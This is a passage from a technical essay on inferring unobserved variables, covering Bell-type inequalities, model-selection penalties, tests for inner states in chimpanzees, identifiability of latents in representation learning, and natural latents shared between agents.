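B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one of the brackets on the right is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The quantity is therefore always 2 or −2, so its average lies between those numbers. In quantum mechanics, the average product of two results is minus the cosine of the angle between the settings. With A at 0°, A′ at 90°, B at 45° and B′ at −45°, the average of the quantity is about −2.83. Experiments agree with quantum mechanics, so no latent meets all the conditions. A latent that violates one of them could still explain the results, for instance if the setting of one detector affected the result at the other.

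John Clauser and colleagues published this form of the inequality in 1969. Arthur Fine later proved that a joint distribution exists if and only if the correlations satisfy this inequality and the three others that come from moving the minus sign. Suppes and colleagues show that Bell's original inequality, which involves only three variables, does not guarantee a joint distribution. For example, three correlations of −0.5 satisfy it but have no joint distribution.

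### Many small causes, or none

Passing the tetrad test doesn't prove that there is a single hidden cause either. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that many small causes can produce the same pattern. Suppose the machine has 1,000 independent, equally strong sources of disturbance, such as bearings, draughts and voltage changes. Each gauge has a continuous scale and adds up the effects of a random selection of these sources. Gauge 1 responds to 810 of them, gauge 2 to 640, gauge 3 to 490 and gauge 4 to 360.

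Gauges 1 and 2 would then share about 518 sources. The correlation between two such sums is the number of shared sources divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

518 / √(810 × 640) ≈ 0.72

This is the same correlation as before, and the other five pairs also match, apart from small variations due to the random selection. The tetrads therefore hold almost exactly, but only about 91 of the 1,000 sources affect all four gauges. If the readings jointly follow bell curves, their averages, spreads and correlations describe them completely, so collecting more of the same readings would not help the agent tell the thousand small causes from one large one. Thomson was arguing against Spearman's general factor, and psychologists still dispute whether that factor is real.

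The gauges might also influence one another directly. In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities such as memory and reasoning help each other develop during childhood. Scores on different intelligence tests would then become correlated even if the abilities started out independent and had no common cause.

A network of direct influences is sometimes exactly equivalent to a model with a latent. Suppose each gauge has a strength and reads +1 or −1. Let s be the sum of the readings, each multiplied by its gauge's strength. Consider a network in which the probability of a pattern of readings is proportional to exp(s²/2). Multiplying out the square shows that the network consists only of links between pairs of gauges, and that each link's strength is the product of the two gauges' strengths. But exp(s²/2) is also the average of exp(ts) when t follows a standard bell curve.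 For any fixed t, exp(ts) is a product of separate terms, one for each gauge, so the gauges are independent given t. The network therefore gives every pattern the same probability as a model with a single latent t.

An agent can distinguish these explanations by intervening. Pushing one needle moves the others only if the gauges influence one another. Removing a single shared load changes all the gauges, whereas removing one disturbance in Thomson's version slightly changes some of them. Without such evidence, the agent can conclude that the gauges are connected, but it would be guessing if it said that a single hidden object connects them.

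### What an extra variable costs

Even if a latent variable could explain the observations, adding it might not improve the model enough to justify the extra parameters. Extra parameters also let a model fit chance patterns, so statisticians subtract a penalty for each one from the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. With natural logarithms, the log-likelihood is measured in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

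The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalizes each parameter by half the natural logarithm of the number of cases, which is about 3.45 nats for 1,000 cases. Suppose an agent has 1,000 sets of readings from ten high-or-low gauges. A model that treats the gauges as independent has ten parameters, one for each gauge. A model with a two-valued latent variable has 21, and a model with links between all 45 pairs of gauges has 55.

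The Akaike information criterion (AIC) has a smaller penalty, one nat per parameter. Sober explains in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* that AIC estimates how accurately a model fitted to old data will predict new data, so it can favour a useful simplification over a model known to be true. The BIC approximates how probable each model is given the data. The table shows how much each model must improve the log-likelihood to score better than the independence model.

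| Model of ten gauges | Parameters | Gain needed under BIC (nats) | Gain needed under AIC (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent gauges | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent with two values | 21 | 38 | 11 |
| Links between all pairs | 55 | 155 | 45 |
| Latent that copies the readings | 1,023 | 3,499 | 1,013 |

A gain of 38 nats over 1,000 cases is small. If each gauge matched the load 90% of the time, the latent variable would gain about 3,000 nats. It would roughly break even if the gauges matched the load only 61% of the time, because weak correlations among 45 pairs add up. The model with all the pairwise links would have to fit the data about 117 nats better than the latent-variable model to score better under the BIC.

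Links require fewer parameters than a latent when only a few gauges are correlated. Each link adds one parameter, so an agent that finds a correlation between just two gauges should add a link rather than a latent, at least if it needs to model only these readings. Connecting three gauges adds three parameters with links and four with a two-valued latent. Connecting four adds six with links and five with the latent. A latent is therefore the better way to connect four or more gauges, assuming both models fit equally well.

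The figure of 38 nats is inexact because the BIC formula assumes that a model's fit gets worse in every direction away from its best parameter setting. This is not true of the latent model if the ten gauges are really independent. The model can then reproduce the data by giving one value of the latent a probability of zero, so that the ten parameters describing the gauges under that value have no effect. It can also make the gauges behave the same way under both values, so that the probability of each value has no effect.

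The BIC penalises these idle parameters in full. In the version with an unused value, the data constrain only 11 of the 21 parameters, one more than under independence. A full Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior over the parameters would therefore penalise the latent by only about 3.5 nats more than independence, apart from a constant. Sumio Watanabe's theory of "singular" models replaces the parameter count with a smaller number for this reason. The problem mostly disappears when the latent strongly affects the gauges. Swapping the labels "heavy" and "light" still gives two best parameter settings, but both are isolated and describe the same model.

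The AIC has a similar difficulty because, as Sober notes, it requires a unique best estimate for each parameter. He gives the example of fitting a straight line to one measurement of the temperature and pressure in a kettle. Infinitely many lines pass through the point, and they make different predictions about the next measurement, so there is no single fitted model to score.

### Testing for an inner state

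The behaviourists' argument against inner states concerned a chain from one stimulus to one response. *Black box inference* (Sober, 1998) proposes a test for such a state that needs two responses, because data on one stimulus and one response can't show whether anything lies between them. *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (Sober, 2018) compares two models of a stimulus with two responses. In one, the stimulus causes an inner state that causes both responses. In the other, the stimulus causes each response separately.

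Suppose that a stimulus produces each of two responses in 60% of animals. If it acts on the responses separately, they are independent, and 36% of the animals should give both. Now suppose instead that the stimulus puts two-thirds of the animals into an inner state, that animals in this state give each response 90% of the time, independently of the other, and that the remaining animals give neither. Each response still occurs in 60% of animals, but 54% should give both. An experimenter can detect this difference without observing the state.

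The test works only if the inner state varies when the stimulus stays the same. If the stimulus put every animal into the state, the responses would be independent again and the state would be undetectable. An experimenter also has to rule out other differences between the animals, such as hunger, that could affect both responses.

Sober applied the test to two experiments. In one, conditioning led to response generalisation, in which training an animal to respond in one way also changes how often it responds in other ways. The other concerned whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", meaning that they form beliefs about what others see, want or know. A chimpanzee that avoids food a rival can see might be thinking about what the rival sees, or it might be following a rule about which way rivals face.

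These possibilities are hard to separate because a mind-reader has to rely on the same visible cues as a behaviour-reader. Researchers call this difficulty the logical problem. Povinelli and Vonk (2003) argue in *Chimpanzee minds* that describing chimpanzees as mind-readers adds no explanatory power and makes the explanation no simpler. Halina replies in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals* that the logical problem is only a version of the theoretician's dilemma, which applies to every science that uses unobserved variables.

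Sober later proposed an experiment based on two tasks from a 2006 study by Alicia Melis and colleagues, in which chimpanzees stole food from a human competitor. The chimpanzees mostly reached through an opaque tunnel rather than a transparent one, and through a quiet trapdoor rather than a noisy one. Sober would give the same animals both tasks in quick succession. A chimpanzee that thinks about what the competitor notices has a reason to make the stealthy choice in both tasks, so making it in one should make it more likely in the other. If the chimpanzee has separate rules about tunnels and noises, Sober expects the two choices to be independent given the set-up.

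In *Snipping or Editing?*, Andrews (2016) objects that a behaviour-reader's rules might be just as unified. A chimpanzee could learn that it gets food when nobody detects it, where "detect" means only that something responds to a feature of its surroundings, as litmus paper does. It could then group silence with hiding behind a rock without any concept of seeing or hearing. Both hypotheses would predict a positive correlation between the tasks. The experiment could still show that the choices share some inner state, but not that the state is a belief about another mind.

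Andrews (2005) had already noted that both sides think chimpanzees use abstract categories such as "same" and "different" to decide how to respond. They disagree mainly about whether any of these inner categories are psychological.

In 1998, Cecilia Heyes proposed another experiment to distinguish between the two hypotheses. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles and learns that the blue pair is opaque and the red pair is transparent. It can then try to steal from someone wearing one of the pairs. It has never watched anyone else wear them, so it seems to need the idea that the goggles affect others' sight as they affected its own. Andrews replies that the chimpanzee might have learned only that it can't do things while wearing the blue pair, and might expect the same of others. Chimpanzees and ravens have since passed versions of this test. Andrews suggests that the two hypotheses may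 not be real alternatives, because a concept that groups behaviour in the right way may itself be a concept of a mental state.

Sober makes a separate argument from parsimony. In experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues, a low-ranking chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant rival. The food was sometimes behind an opaque or transparent barrier, and sometimes the rival was absent when the experimenters hid the food. A behaviour-reading model in which the low-ranking animal has separate beliefs about opaque barriers, transparent barriers and the rival's presence needs six parameters. A mind-reading model needs only two, the probabilities of taking food that the rival has seen and food that it hasn't. The AIC therefore favours the behaviour-reading model only if its maximised log-likelihood is more than four nats higher.

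To estimate these parameters, Sober assumes that the physical set-up fully determines what the animal believes. The beliefs then don't vary within a set-up, so a test based on correlations between two responses could not detect them. The case for the mind-reading model therefore rests on parsimony alone, which depends on how one writes the rival model. Andrews's "detection" rule could combine the separate beliefs and use the same number of parameters as the mind-reading model.

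*Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) also argues that Sober's use of parsimony fails to solve the logical problem. It recommends applying the same criteria to the chimpanzees' own mental models. A simpler model of other animals' behaviour could give a chimpanzee an evolutionary advantage. In a later chapter, Clatterbuck says that such considerations show why an intervening variable is useful, but don't provide a way to test whether an animal uses one.

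A latent inferred in one setting can also help an agent make accurate predictions in another. *Hayley Clatterbuck, The Logic Problem and the Theoretician's Dilemma* (2018), a review of one of Clatterbuck's essays, gives an example from brain imaging. Biwei Huang used scans from one laboratory to estimate how strongly brain regions influence one another, and found connections whose strengths distinguished autistic people from others. The same connections helped to identify autistic people in scans from several other laboratories. According to the review, researchers who tried to do this by directly comparing correlations between signals were not as accurate.

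## When do the data settle which unobserved variable it is?

Different hidden variables can produce the same gauge readings, so even good evidence that a hidden variable connects the gauges doesn't settle which variable it is. Statisticians call a model identifiable if different settings of its parameters always give the observables different probability distributions. If a model isn't identifiable, unlimited data would determine the distribution of the observables exactly, but not which of the settings that produce it is correct.

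*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates the definition with a simulated coin. A computer draws a hidden number from a bell curve and prints "heads" if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio of the curve's mean to its standard deviation, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same chance as a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 10. Someone who sees only the tosses can learn the ratio but not the mean or the standard deviation.

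### Which differences matter

Few models with latents are identifiable in this strict sense, if only because swapping labels such as "heavy" and "light" doesn't change the readings. Researchers therefore specify a class of differences to ignore, and call the latents identifiable up to that class if the data and the model's assumptions settle everything else. The table shows the usual classes for a machine with two continuous latents, a load L and a temperature T.

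| Differences ignored | A pair that then counts as equivalent to L and T |
|---|---|
| Relabelling and rescaling | −2T and 5L |
| Uneven stretching of each latent's scale | T³ and L³ |
| Rotation | (L + T)/√2 and (T − L)/√2 |
| Linear mixing | L + 3T and 2L − T |
| Arbitrary mixing | L + T³ and T − (L + T³)³ |

How much ambiguity about the latent variables is acceptable depends on what they are used for. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, describe a robot whose model stores a red block in one slot and a blue block in another. Swapping the slots, along with the actions that refer to them, changes none of the robot's predictions or decisions. An agent that only forecasts its gauge readings could tolerate even arbitrary mixing of the latent variables, since it can undo the mixing when it computes the forecast, but an agent that has to keep the load low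 needs to know which variable represents the load.

### Turning two latents by 45 degrees

Suppose the machine's four gauges have continuous scales, and that L and T are independent and follow standard bell curves. The left half of the table gives each gauge's correlations with L and T, called its loadings. The right half gives its loadings on the sum S = (L + T)/√2 and the difference D = (T − L)/√2, which are L and T rotated by 45 degrees.

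| Gauge | Load L | Temperature T | Sum S | Difference D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.85 |

The correlation between two gauges is the product of their loadings on one latent plus the product of their loadings on the other. For gauges 1 and 2, the load and temperature give 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.48. The sum and difference give 0.57 × 0.85 − 0.57 × 0, which is also 0.48. Both sets of latents also give the same correlation for each of the other five pairs.

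The rest of the distribution doesn't help. A plot of many values of L against T is a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation, so S and D are also independent and each follows a standard bell curve. The gauges' readings then jointly follow bell curves too, so they contain no further information about which pair is right. Rotating L and T by any angle other than 45 degrees gives another pair of latents that fits equally well.

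Preferring the simpler description doesn't settle the matter in this example, because whichever pair of latents the agent chooses, two gauges respond to one latent and two respond to both. The readings fail the tetrad test, which rules out a single latent, but they don't determine what the two latents are. The choice matters when somebody acts on the machine. Removing the load changes both S and D, so an agent that assumed it could change S without changing D would make wrong predictions.

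### Independent component analysis

Rotation goes undetected only because bell curves form a round cloud, which looks the same after any turn. Suppose instead that the load and the temperature independently take the values +1 and −1 with equal probability. Their four combinations form the corners of a square. After a 45-degree turn, either the sum S or the difference D is always 0, and the other is ±√2. S and D are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, so an agent that requires independent latents can reject them.

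This is the principle behind independent component analysis, a method for recovering the separate sources of mixed signals. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to a bell curve than the variables themselves are, so the method looks for the combinations least like a bell curve. In the example, the average fourth power is 1 for the load, 2 for S and 3 for a standard bell curve. The sources are then identifiable up to their order, sign and scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the proof that this works to the 1950s, although it became well known through a 1994 paper by Pierre Comon.

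The basic method assumes as many sources as observables and no measurement noise. With noise, an agent might learn the loadings exactly and still be unable to recover the load's value at a given moment.

### When the mixing is curved

A camera's pixels aren't weighted sums of an object's position and colour, so machine learning needs results that allow nonlinear mixing. In 1999 Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that when the mixing is nonlinear, assuming the latents are independent is not enough to identify them, whatever distributions they follow.

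One way to see why is to stretch each latent's scale until both follow the same bell curve, rotate the pair, and then undo the stretching. This produces two new latents that are independent and have the same distributions as the old ones, though each depends on both originals. An adjusted mixing function turns them into the same observations. If the latents already follow the same bell curve, one can also turn each point around the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre, which leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

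*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a version of this result for the methods popular at the time, which tried to learn one variable for each independent factor in a set of images. For any solution that separates the factors perfectly, infinitely many others mix all of them and fit the images equally well.

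They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven sets of images with known factors, such as an object's shape and position. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method. They found no reliable way to tell which models had separated the factors unless they looked at the true factors. They concluded that learning to separate factors without being given them requires assumptions about both the model and the data, and that researchers should state those assumptions.

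### What can break the tie

Time is one source of extra information. Suppose the load's correlation with its own value an hour earlier is 0.9, while the temperature's is 0.5. The load is no help in predicting the temperature an hour later, but the current sum S has a correlation of −0.2 with the difference D an hour later. The agent can therefore reject S and D as the latents even if all the distributions are bell curves. This works only because the two latents change at different speeds. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that suitable structure in time, or an observed "auxiliary" variable that changes the latents' distributions, can also identify latents under nonlinear mixing. The time of day might be such a variable for the machine if the temperature varies more in the afternoon.

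A second set of sensors can help too. If a camera's images depend on the load and the lighting, while a scale's readings depend only on the load, the load is the variable they share. Comparing classes of observations helps in a similar way. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, proved that a learner can identify hidden concepts from sufficiently diverse classes without assuming a particular type of concept or mixing function. If only some concepts meet the conditions, the guarantee can still cover those.

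Causal representation learning tries to recover hidden causes, and their influences on one another, from raw data such as images. It relies mainly on interventions. Suppose a technician swaps the load without affecting the temperature. If the agent assumes that each such action changes only one latent variable, it can reject S and D, because the swap changes both.

Much depends on that assumption. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) imagine a scientist who believes that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will not change A. A colleague sets B to 5, and A changes. The scientist replies that the colleague must have intervened on A as well, and accepts as tests only experiments in which A stays the same. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this rule no experiment can refute a causal model that fits the passive data.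 An agent committed to S and D could likewise treat every swap of the load as an intervention on both. The experiment settles the question only if the agent has decided in advance, on other grounds, which actions count as interventions on a single variable.

### A world model that recovers its latents up to rotation

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved an identifiability theorem for LeJEPA, a method that AI researchers already used. LeJEPA is a type of joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which trains an encoder to give similar vectors to related observations, such as two nearby frames of a video, without reproducing the pixels. An encoder could do this trivially by giving every frame the same vector, so LeJEPA prevents this by pushing the distribution of the vectors towards a standard bell curve in every direction.

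The theorem concerns a world with N latents, z, which an unknown and possibly very nonlinear process turns into observations. It assumes that the latents are independent of one another and change independently, that their distribution stays the same over time, and that each latent's next value is a function of its current value plus independent noise. For the main result, the latents also follow standard bell curves and change according to

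z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the correlation between each latent's current and next values.

The encoder produces the vector h(z) when the latents are z. Training minimises the average squared distance between h(z′) and h(z), while requiring h(z) to follow a standard bell curve in N dimensions. The encoder has as many outputs as the world has latents.

This objective favours a linear encoding because nonlinear functions of the latents are less stable over time. Any finite-variance function of a bell-curve variable splits into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts, known as Hermite polynomials. From one moment to the next, the linear part has a correlation of ρ with itself, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and an output has a variance of 1, of which 80% is linear and 20% cubic. Its correlation over time is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2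 × 0.729, or about 0.866, and its average squared change is about 0.268. A purely linear output with the same variance has a correlation of 0.9 and an average squared change of 0.2.

The best encoder is therefore linear in the true latents, and the bell-curve condition allows only rotations and reflections of them. The spiral from the previous example fits single snapshots perfectly, but it is ruled out here because it increases the average distance between successive vectors. A plain rotation is still possible because it preserves all distances. For the machine, the encoder could output either the load and the temperature or S and D. Differences in speed can't show which pair is right, since every latent in this world has the same ρ.

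Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse. In any world that meets the three general assumptions, if every optimal encoder with uncorrelated outputs of equal variance is linear, the latents must follow bell curves. The objective is best met by whichever function of a latent changes most slowly. For other distributions that function is curved, so it keeps the latent's values in order but distorts the distances between them. The guarantee therefore holds only for bell curves, the one case in which linear independent component analysis fails.

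A trained encoder only approximates the optimum. If its outputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, but their total squared change exceeds the minimum by δ, the squared error in recovering the latents is at most D + D², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). If ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.018, the bound is 0.11.

In simulations that met the assumptions, linear functions of the encoder's outputs explained more than 99.9% of the variance in the true latents, even with 2,048 latents. The researchers then gave the encoder only images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from bell curves, the share of variance explained reached 95%. When they used recordings of the arm pursuing goals under a trained controller, the true angles explained at most half of the variance in the encoder's outputs. The outputs explained more of the variance in the angles, about 80% for one and 78% for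 the other when frames were eight steps apart.

Goal-directed movement broke several assumptions at once. The angles didn't follow bell curves, the two joints changed at different rates, and their movement had limits. The experiment therefore can't isolate which violation caused the failure, but it shows that the same machine can be identifiable or not depending on how an agent behaves while collecting data. Klindt and colleagues suggest exploring in something like a random walk.

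They also proved that an agent can plan as well with the rotated latents as with the true ones, provided that rotation doesn't change the objective it minimises. The length of a path to a goal meets this condition, but the weight of a load doesn't. An owner who wants a light load whatever the temperature would still need to find the direction that corresponds to the load.

### Recovering individual latents

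In *DSReg* (October 2026), Zheng, Klindt and colleagues showed how to remove the remaining rotation. Rotating bell-curve latents doesn't change their distribution, so the method uses the set of observables each latent affects, called its dependency footprint. Mixing two latents generally gives the mixtures larger footprints, so the method chooses the rotation with the fewest dependencies between latents and observables. It recovers the latents, except for their order and signs, if no two have the same footprint and their effects don't cancel out.

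The four gauges show why the second condition is necessary. The load affects gauges 1, 2 and 4, and the temperature affects gauges 2, 3 and 4, for a total of six dependencies. The sum S and the difference D also have six, because the effects of load and temperature cancel exactly in two places. If gauges 2 and 4 instead responded less and less to each extra kilogram as the load grew, but steadily to temperature, no fixed mixture could cancel the effects at every load. S and D would then each affect all four gauges, for a total of eight dependencies, so the method would choose the load and the temperature.

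Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another. For example, a lamp's brightness could affect every pixel in an image, while an object's position affects only some. If two latents affect exactly the same observables, the method can narrow them down to a pair but can't separate them, as happened in the researchers' simulations. On encoders trained from images in two of the test environments, the method did as well as a procedure that used the true latents to choose the rotation. All the tests used simulated or rendered scenes, and the researchers haven't yet tried the method on a physical robot.

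### Nearly identifiable, or identifiable in part

All these guarantees restrict how the latents are distributed, how they change, or how they affect the observables. *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* (Cui and Xu, November 2026) studies the case where the latents' distribution can have almost any shape. In its model, each observable is "high" or "low", and the probability that it is high is a known S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the latents. The observables are independent given the latents. A machine with a continuous load and gauges that show only "high" or "low" fits this model.

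Exact identifiability provably fails for almost every setting of the parameters, even if we ignore rotations. A small change in the distribution of loads can compensate for a slight change in a gauge's sensitivity, so that every pattern of readings keeps exactly the same probability. Fixing the distribution's average, its spread and any finite number of similar quantities doesn't prevent this.

But this ambiguity is tiny when there are many observables. With p of them, the largest possible discrepancy between two equivalent sets of parameters is at most

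C × exp(−c × (log p)²)

for some constants C and c. If both constants were 1, the limit would be about 0.005 for ten observables and 0.0000000006 for a hundred. In a simulation with one latent and six observables, the researchers multiplied all the sensitivities by a common factor. The distribution of loads could hide the change only if the factor differed from 1 by about 10⁻³⁴ or less. The ambiguity was larger with three latents. The guarantee for the latents' own distribution is also much weaker, with a limit that shrinks only in proportion to 1/√p.

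Weaker assumptions can also suffice if the learner identifies fewer latents. A self-driving car, for example, needs the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles but not their colours. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner can separate the latents relevant to its tasks from the others without interventions and without assuming a particular form of mixing.

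The method first works out when each task is active. It treats a task as a joint result of actions at different times, so once the task is known, each action gives information about the others. For instance, if a delivery arrived exactly on time and the first half of the journey was slow, the second half must have been fast. The method tests for such dependence between two periods, holding fixed the states just before and after the moments it compares. It then limits the number of latent variables for each task. The proof assumes that each observation fully determines the hidden state, which isn't true of gauges with random errors.

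### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Researchers check whether a method has recovered the right unobserved variables by running it on data where they know the true ones and scoring the result. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) constructed representations of known quality and found that all the common scores can mislead.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), one of the scores used to test *DSReg*, pairs each true latent with a different learned variable and averages the absolute correlations of the pairs. The MCC can be high just because the true latents are correlated. Suppose one learned variable is the load plus half the temperature, and the other is the temperature plus half the load. The MCC is 0.89 if load and temperature are independent, but 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, although the mixing is the same.

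The MCC also leaves out latents that aren't matched to a learned variable, so a representation that captures one latent out of ten can get a perfect score. With few samples, some learned variable will correlate strongly with each latent by chance. In one test with half as many learned variables as samples, random noise scored 0.83. Joshi and colleagues consider the score unreliable when there is more than about one learned variable for every ten samples. Studies of features inside language models commonly exceed that ratio.

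R², the share of variance explained by a linear function, stayed near zero for noise, but it is 1 for any linear mixture of the latents. It is therefore suitable for checking the LeJEPA theorem but cannot show whether a model has separated load from temperature.

### A test on a physical system

Simulated data usually follow the assumptions of the method being tested. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a real optical device instead. A lamp with adjustable red, green and blue light shines down a tunnel through two rotating polarising filters, while a camera and several sensors record the result. The five unobserved variables are the three brightness settings and the two filter angles. Different settings produce different images, and a neural network trained on labelled examples could predict all five variables,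 so the images contained the information needed to recover them.

The researchers tested one method from each of three families. The first used interventions, with 10,000 images from each of six conditions. Its MCC was 0.89 on images from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel but only 0.29 on real images, and five training runs produced very different causal graphs. The method assumes the latents completely determine the image, but real lamps flicker and cameras add noise. Because the latents in this test were correlated, even the 0.89 may overstate how well the method recovered them.

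The second method compared different sets of sensors. It recovered the colour settings that the camera shared with the light sensors, but not the filter angles that the camera shared with the angle sensors, even though each angle sensor measured its angle almost perfectly. The third method used sequences in which the researchers changed at most one setting at a time and labelled which one they changed. On average, each learned group of variables explained only 9% of the variance in the setting it was supposed to represent.

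The second and third methods did about as badly on simulated images, so real-world noise can't be the whole explanation. Gamella and colleagues couldn't rule out unsuitable network designs or too little data. An identifiability theorem describes the best solution given unlimited data, but training may never reach that solution. The study tested only one method from each family, and all three predate the 2026 theorems.

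### Identifiable does not mean real

Identifiability theorems assume that the world has true latents and address whether a learner can recover them. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that observations alone can't show whether those latents follow bell curves, and mention a structuralist view of them as a possibly more neutral alternative. Research on natural latents doesn't assume a true latent, and instead examines when one agent's latents determine another's.

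Even the number of latents can be ambiguous. Cui and Xu proved that adding a latent that barely affects the observables can leave the observables' distribution exactly the same, if the distribution of the other latents changes slightly. More than one set of latents can also be correct. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit with a temperature, a resistance, a current and a voltage. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. A model with all four is correct, and so is one with just temperature and current. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the task.

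A latent variable can be identifiable even when nothing real corresponds to it. If Thomson's thousand small disturbances move the four gauges, the data still determine the loadings, up to sign, in a linear model with one latent variable, although no single cause in the machine corresponds to that variable.

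## When will two agents arrive at the same unobserved variables?

Two agents with the same observations might infer the same unobserved variables, or they might make identical predictions using quite different ones. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous. In practice, people's concepts match well enough for language to work. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word.

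Two mathematical theories describe how an agent could choose latents that other agents will have too. John Wentworth and David Lorell's theory of natural latents concerns a single latent that several observables share. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, concerns a system of latents, each relevant to only some of the observables.

### Natural latents

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, have their own generative models. They give the same probabilities to every combination of values of two observables, X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. Each has a latent that makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever Bob's latent is. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she can be sure of this if and only if her latent is natural, which means that it satisfies two conditions:

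- Mediation: the observables are independent of one another given the latent.
- Redundancy: each observable determines the latent by itself.

One of their examples is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. The observables are the detailed states of two small regions some distance apart. Molecular motion is chaotic, so once Alice knows the temperature, she can learn almost nothing more about one region from the details of the other. She could also measure the temperature from either region alone. A cubic millimetre of ordinary air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, and their speeds give the temperature to within a few parts in a billion.

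The load on the machine satisfies mediation exactly, but a single gauge doesn't determine it. Wentworth and Lorell measure the redundancy error as the entropy left in the latent once an agent knows one observable. One gauge leaves 0.47 bits of the load's original 1 bit. Alice can reduce this error by grouping the gauges. If she treats gauges 1 and 2 as one observable and gauges 3 and 4 as another, each pair leaves 0.26 bits. With twenty gauges in two groups of ten, each group leaves about 0.003 bits, so the load is very nearly a natural latent.

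### Why the conditions guarantee a translation

The central theorem is that a latent satisfying mediation determines every variable that satisfies redundancy. Let M be Bob's latent, and let R be a variable that Alice can compute from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of M is fixed, so the result Alice computes from X₁ is independent of the result she computes from X₂. But both results are R, so they always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. If R could still be "heavy" or "light" with equal probability, the two results would differ half the time. R therefore has only one possible value for each value of M.

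The theorem also holds approximately. Call the information that X₁ and X₂ still give about each other, once M is known, the mediation error. Then

H(R | M) ≤ mediation error + redundancy error for X₁ + redundancy error for X₂

where H(R | M) is the average entropy that R has left once Bob knows M. For the load and two groups of ten gauges, any latent of Bob's that makes the groups independent leaves at most about 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the load.

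Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The majority side in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority side, mostly from coins that are close to fair. The theorem therefore implies that knowing the bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side, and a more careful version of the proof halves this bound to 0.058. Direct calculation puts the remaining uncertainty at about 0.04 bits.

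The majority side is not a natural latent, because it fails mediation. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and knowing only that heads is in the majority doesn't explain that correlation.

The theorem shows that the two conditions are enough to guarantee a translation. They are also necessary, because Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent. This makes X₁ and X₂ independent in the same trivial way as Suppes and Zanotti's latent that copies the data. Bob's latent then determines Alice's only if Alice's is a function of X₁. Bob might equally use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too. These two requirements are the redundancy condition. Identifiability theorems show that weaker conditions are enough if Alice can rule out such choices, for example because she and Bob make the same assumptions about the form of the model.

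The translation may go only one way, since Bob's latent can contain extra detail. But if both latents are natural, each determines the other. A natural latent is the smallest latent that satisfies mediation and the largest that satisfies redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this could lead many different minds to the same concepts. A system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel has a reason to keep the smallest mediating variable, and a system that must tolerate losing any one input has a reason to track what all its inputs share. This argument is an intuition that they have not proved.

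They also apply the result to scientific theories. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world and uses a natural latent to connect them, any later theory that fully explains the connection will contain that latent in some form.

### Condensation

Observables can share information without having a natural latent over all of them. Suppose four gauges make no errors. Gauges 1 and 2 show whether the load is heavy or light, and gauges 3 and 4 show whether the temperature, which is independent of the load, is hot or cold. No natural latent exists over all four, because a latent that makes them independent must include both load and temperature, and no gauge shows both. The natural description has two latents, each shared by two gauges.

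Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory of condensation using an information desk, where clerks answer questions from a known list by looking in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it is relevant to. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to minimize the amount of text fetched, without counting shelf space or the clerk's thinking.

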